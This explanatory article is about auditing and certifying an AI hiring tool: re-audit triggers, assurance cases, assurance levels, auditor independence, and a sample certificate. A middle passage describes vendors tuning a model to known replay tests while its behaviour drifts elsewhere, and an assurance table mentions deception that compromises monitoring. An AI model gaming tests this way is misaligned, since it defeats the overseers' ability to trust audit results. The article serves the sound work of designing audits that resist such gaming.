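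The vendor can prepare for short notice by having the auditor test a second model, preferably from another provider. Otherwise, the retailer's recruiters will have to read every application themselves until the new audit is finished.

### Choosing when to audit again

New York's rule of one audit a year is the easiest to follow. But if the model changes at a random time, the next yearly audit is six months away on average. The hiring tool would reject about 4,200 people before that audit, compared with about 1,050 before the next test if tests were quarterly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new American service for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of the agent.

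Facchini would audit a model again after events such as a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed system fingerprint. This avoids both needless audits and long waits, but only if somebody learns of the event. It can still lead to too many audits, since an unfamiliar fingerprint, for example, justifies a quick check but hardly a full audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and security once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor the API's behaviour continuously and automatically. A "live" certificate would record the conditions it depends on, and the auditor would flag or downgrade it if one of them changed materially. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no agreement on what counts as material for an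 AI model, and warns auditors not to overreact.

The retailer can use the weekly replay of saved applications as the continuous monitoring. The certificate still needs an expiry date, because the replay cannot show how the tool treats new kinds of applicants.

### Matching the response to the change

Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers with different duties for different kinds of change:

- *Capability triggers.* The model's results shift by more than a set amount on a group of standard tests, it starts refusing noticeably more or fewer requests, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must evaluate it again in full.
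- *Drift triggers.* The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit, or it follows a required output format less reliably. The provider must update its documentation.
- *Component triggers.* The provider changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety classifier or the tools it can use. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

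One event can set off several of these triggers. According to Facchini, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Adding the filter would be a component trigger, so Anthropic would have to disclose the filter. If tests then showed that the model refused many more requests, the model would also need a full evaluation.

Abraham and Bucknall do not settle where the limits should be, and the right limits depend on how the model is used. A hiring tool can become unfair without gaining any new ability, so its triggers should be based on decisions about applicants. A confirmed change in more than about 2 percent of decisions on the replayed applications would be a better reason for a new audit than a shift in maths scores.

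They also object to their own proposal on the grounds that providers may tune their models to the known tests while behaviour drifts elsewhere. The hiring vendor could do this easily, because the 400 replayed applications pass through its own software every week. It could train each new version to repeat the old decisions on them.

Changing the tests regularly, or keeping some of them secret, makes it harder for a vendor to tune its tool to them. Suppose the auditor keeps back 200 applications and sends them to the old and new versions only when the vendor proposes an update. If decisions change on 4 of the 400 applications the vendor has already seen but on 16 of the 200 it hasn't, the vendor has probably tuned the tool to the familiar set. The auditor can use each hidden application only once, since the vendor has a copy afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall expect such measures to reduce the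 problem without removing it.

Component triggers are harder to game in this way because they depend on what the company changed, not on a test result. But they rely on the company to report its changes honestly.

### What the certificate covers

A vendor can advertise a certificate that has little to do with how its tool treats applicants. Auditors can certify a model, a whole system, or a company's management system, meaning the way it manages its AI work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems.

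| Certified object | What the auditor could write about the retailer's case | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | This model's scores agreed with recruiters' judgements in a set test | New weights, or retirement by the provider |
| System | This release, with a cut-off of 70, wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants | A change to the model, prompt, filter, cut-off or use |
| Management system | The vendor has a procedure for testing updates and keeps records of it | The vendor abandons the procedure or fails an inspection |

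The management certificate can remain valid when the vendor changes models, but it contains the least information about the people the tool rejects. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or related fields, and many gave ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard that checks whether a process exists but not whether it is any good. One auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria with either a tiny or an enormous effort. Some interviewees thought imperfect standards were still worth adopting as a step towards shared practices, while others feared that they would reduce assurance to symbolic compliance.

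An assessor can learn more from a management certificate by asking for evidence that the vendor follows the procedure. The vendor should be able to show, for its last few model changes, what it tested, what it found and who approved the release. If the vendor has never rejected or delayed an update, it may not be following the procedure.

For the hiring tool, the certificate should cover the system. The model affects applicants only in combination with its prompt and cut-off, and an excellent procedure can still produce a bad tool.

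### Writing down the assumptions

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. Engineers first used such cases in industries where failures can kill people. ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, divides them into goals, claims, arguments and evidence. An assumption is a claim that the author accepts without further support, and some notations record assumptions next to the claim they affect. (The guidance is under review because of a change in the law.)

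A case for the hiring tool might begin like this:

- **Goal.** Qualified applicants should have a fair chance of reaching a recruiter.
- **Claim.** Until 31 May 2027, the tool will wrongly reject no more than 15 percent of qualified applicants.
- **Evidence.** In January it wrongly rejected 40 of 400, or 10 percent. The 95 percent range is about 7 to 13 percent.
- **Argument.** The rate in a later month can differ from the measured one because of sampling error, different applicants or a changed tool. The range allows for sampling error, and the weekly replay checks for a changed tool.
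- **Assumption.** Later applicants will resemble those in the test.

The argument supports the claim of 15 percent for January but not for the months that follow. The replay raises an alarm only when at least 9 of the 400 decisions change. If 8 change, there is no alarm, but the true rate of change could be as high as about 3.6 percent. If qualified applicants are affected as often as everyone else and every change goes against them, the error rate could rise from 13 to nearly 17 percent without an alarm. The auditor can either raise the figure to 17 percent or certify only what the tool did on the test dates.

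The auditor could claim that the tool can do nothing except return a score, using the vendor's code and a test of the tool's restrictions as evidence. The auditor should not make the broader claim that the model is free of hidden behaviour.

The ICO suggests that vendors offer potential buyers an assurance case, with the sensitive evidence kept in a repository that only auditors and similar reviewers can open. This could work well for the vendor's prompts and scoring code. But the vendor would also choose which claims to make, and a tidy structure can make a selective argument look complete. A buyer should therefore list the claims they expect and check which are missing. For example, if the case does not mention older applicants, the buyer should ask for the results for that group.

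### How much confidence to report

A finding deserves more trust after a year of unrestricted investigation than after three weeks of API queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each audit report state which of the paper's four assurance levels applies. The paper's cost estimates are for audits of leading AI companies and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
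|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some training data | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
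| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal, published in January 2026, described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible at the time. Even at level 1, an auditor may find real faults, such as a broken safety filter, but the conclusions go out of date quickly.

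In an audit of the hiring tool, the auditor's access to the provider's model is level 1 at best, since it consists of little more than the API and public documents. Access to the vendor's prompt, code and fine-tuning data is closer to level 2. The certificate should give both levels, because a single overall level would hide the difference.

At the proposal's lowest price, an audit would cost the retailer $25 for each of its 12,000 yearly applications. For a vendor that screens 10 million applications a year, the same audit would cost 3 cents per application. An audit of a hiring tool is narrower and should be cheaper, but it still makes sense for the vendor to pay for the shared parts. Each customer would then pay only for tests on its own applicants.

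### Who is fit to sign it

The drawback of that arrangement is that the vendor would be paying for a judgement on its own product. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment never depend on the result, that auditors not sell consulting to the companies they audit, and that no single client provide too much of their income. In other fields, the limit is typically 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that these measures are not enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again, and calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors.

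Groves and colleagues use stricter terms than most of the industry, calling an assessment "third-party" only if the assessor has no contract with the organisation being assessed, for instance because a government appointed the assessor. By that standard, an auditor the retailer hires is independent of the vendor but not of the retailer. The retailer may also want a good result, because it has used the tool to reject thousands of people. The certificate should disclose who paid for the audit and what other work the auditor does for any of the companies involved.

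Competence is just as hard to judge. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that assurance needs technical, legal and risk-management skills, and that a team is more likely than one person to have them all. For the hiring tool, the team could include a statistician, an employment lawyer and somebody who has recruited shop staff. Nearly all interviewees wanted some form of certification or accreditation for auditors, but they disagreed about who should grant it. Several suggested that their own organisation was best placed to lead the development of standards.

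Demand for auditors is growing before anyone has settled these questions. In the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) argues that a new Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large companies have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

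Desai points out that the White House Accord behind this commitment does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet the commitment by hiring a firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points unspecified.

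Until an accepted qualification for auditors exists, the retailer can ask to see a prospective auditor's past reports and ask whether the firm has ever refused a certificate. A firm that has never refused one may have had only good clients, but the retailer should still ask how it handles disagreements.

### A certificate for the hiring tool

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a report list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused. The company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft without influencing the conclusions. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

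The certificate below uses invented results. Before the tests, the retailer set a limit of 15 percent for wrongly rejected applicants, both overall and for those over fifty.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Release 4.2 of the vendor's tool, with model screen-ft-2026-11-03, prompt version 17, vendor's filter 2.1 and a cut-off of 70; full identity record attached |
| Use | First screening for entry-level jobs at this retailer |
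| Dates | Tests on 12 and 26 January 2027; certificate issued on 15 February 2027 |
| Auditor | Paid by the retailer; no other work for the retailer, vendor or provider |
| Assurance level | Limited for the provider's model; moderate for the vendor's prompt, code and fine-tuning data |
| Main result | Wrongly rejected 40 of 400 qualified applicants on 12 January (10 percent, range 7 to 13) and 41 of the same 400 on 26 January; within the limit |
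| Not established | Whether the tool meets the limit for applicants over fifty (10 of 100 wrongly rejected, range 5 to 18 percent) |
| Unknown data | The auditor did not see the provider's training data and cannot rule out hidden reactions to untested phrases |
| Permitted changes | New descriptions of entry-level jobs; an update for applicants with gaps in their work history, if it passes the declared-envelope test against the January version |
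| Suspended by | Any other change to the model, prompt, filters or cut-off; use for other jobs; a replay alarm confirmed on a second day |
| Quick check after | An unfamiliar system fingerprint, or notice of a change to the provider's servers |
| New audit starts after | Notice that the provider will retire the model |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or the day the provider retires the model, if earlier |
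| Current status | Valid, under review or withdrawn, on the auditor's website |

The entry for applicants over fifty may surprise the retailer, because their measured error rate is the same as everyone else's. But a sample of 100 is too small to show that the true rate is below 15 percent. If the tool kept making errors at the same rate, the auditor would need a sample of about 200 older applicants to show that. Until then, the retailer could ask recruiters to check every rejection of an older applicant.

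The expiry date comes from an assumption in the assurance case. The test applications arrived between early November and mid-January, when many people want Christmas work. From June, the retailer expects students who want summer jobs, and the auditor has no evidence about how the tool treats them. After 31 May, recruiters should review the tool's rejections again until the auditor has tested it on enough of the new applicants.

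The auditor, not the vendor, should control the certificate's status on the website, because otherwise the vendor would have to announce that its own product had lost its certificate. A customer who finds an old copy of the certificate in a sales brochure can then check the website to see whether it is still valid.

The retailer should also describe the certificate carefully to applicants. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. People who believe this could easily take "certified" on a careers page to mean that an authority had approved the tool as fair. A more accurate notice would say "An independent auditor tested this tool in January 2027" and link to the results.
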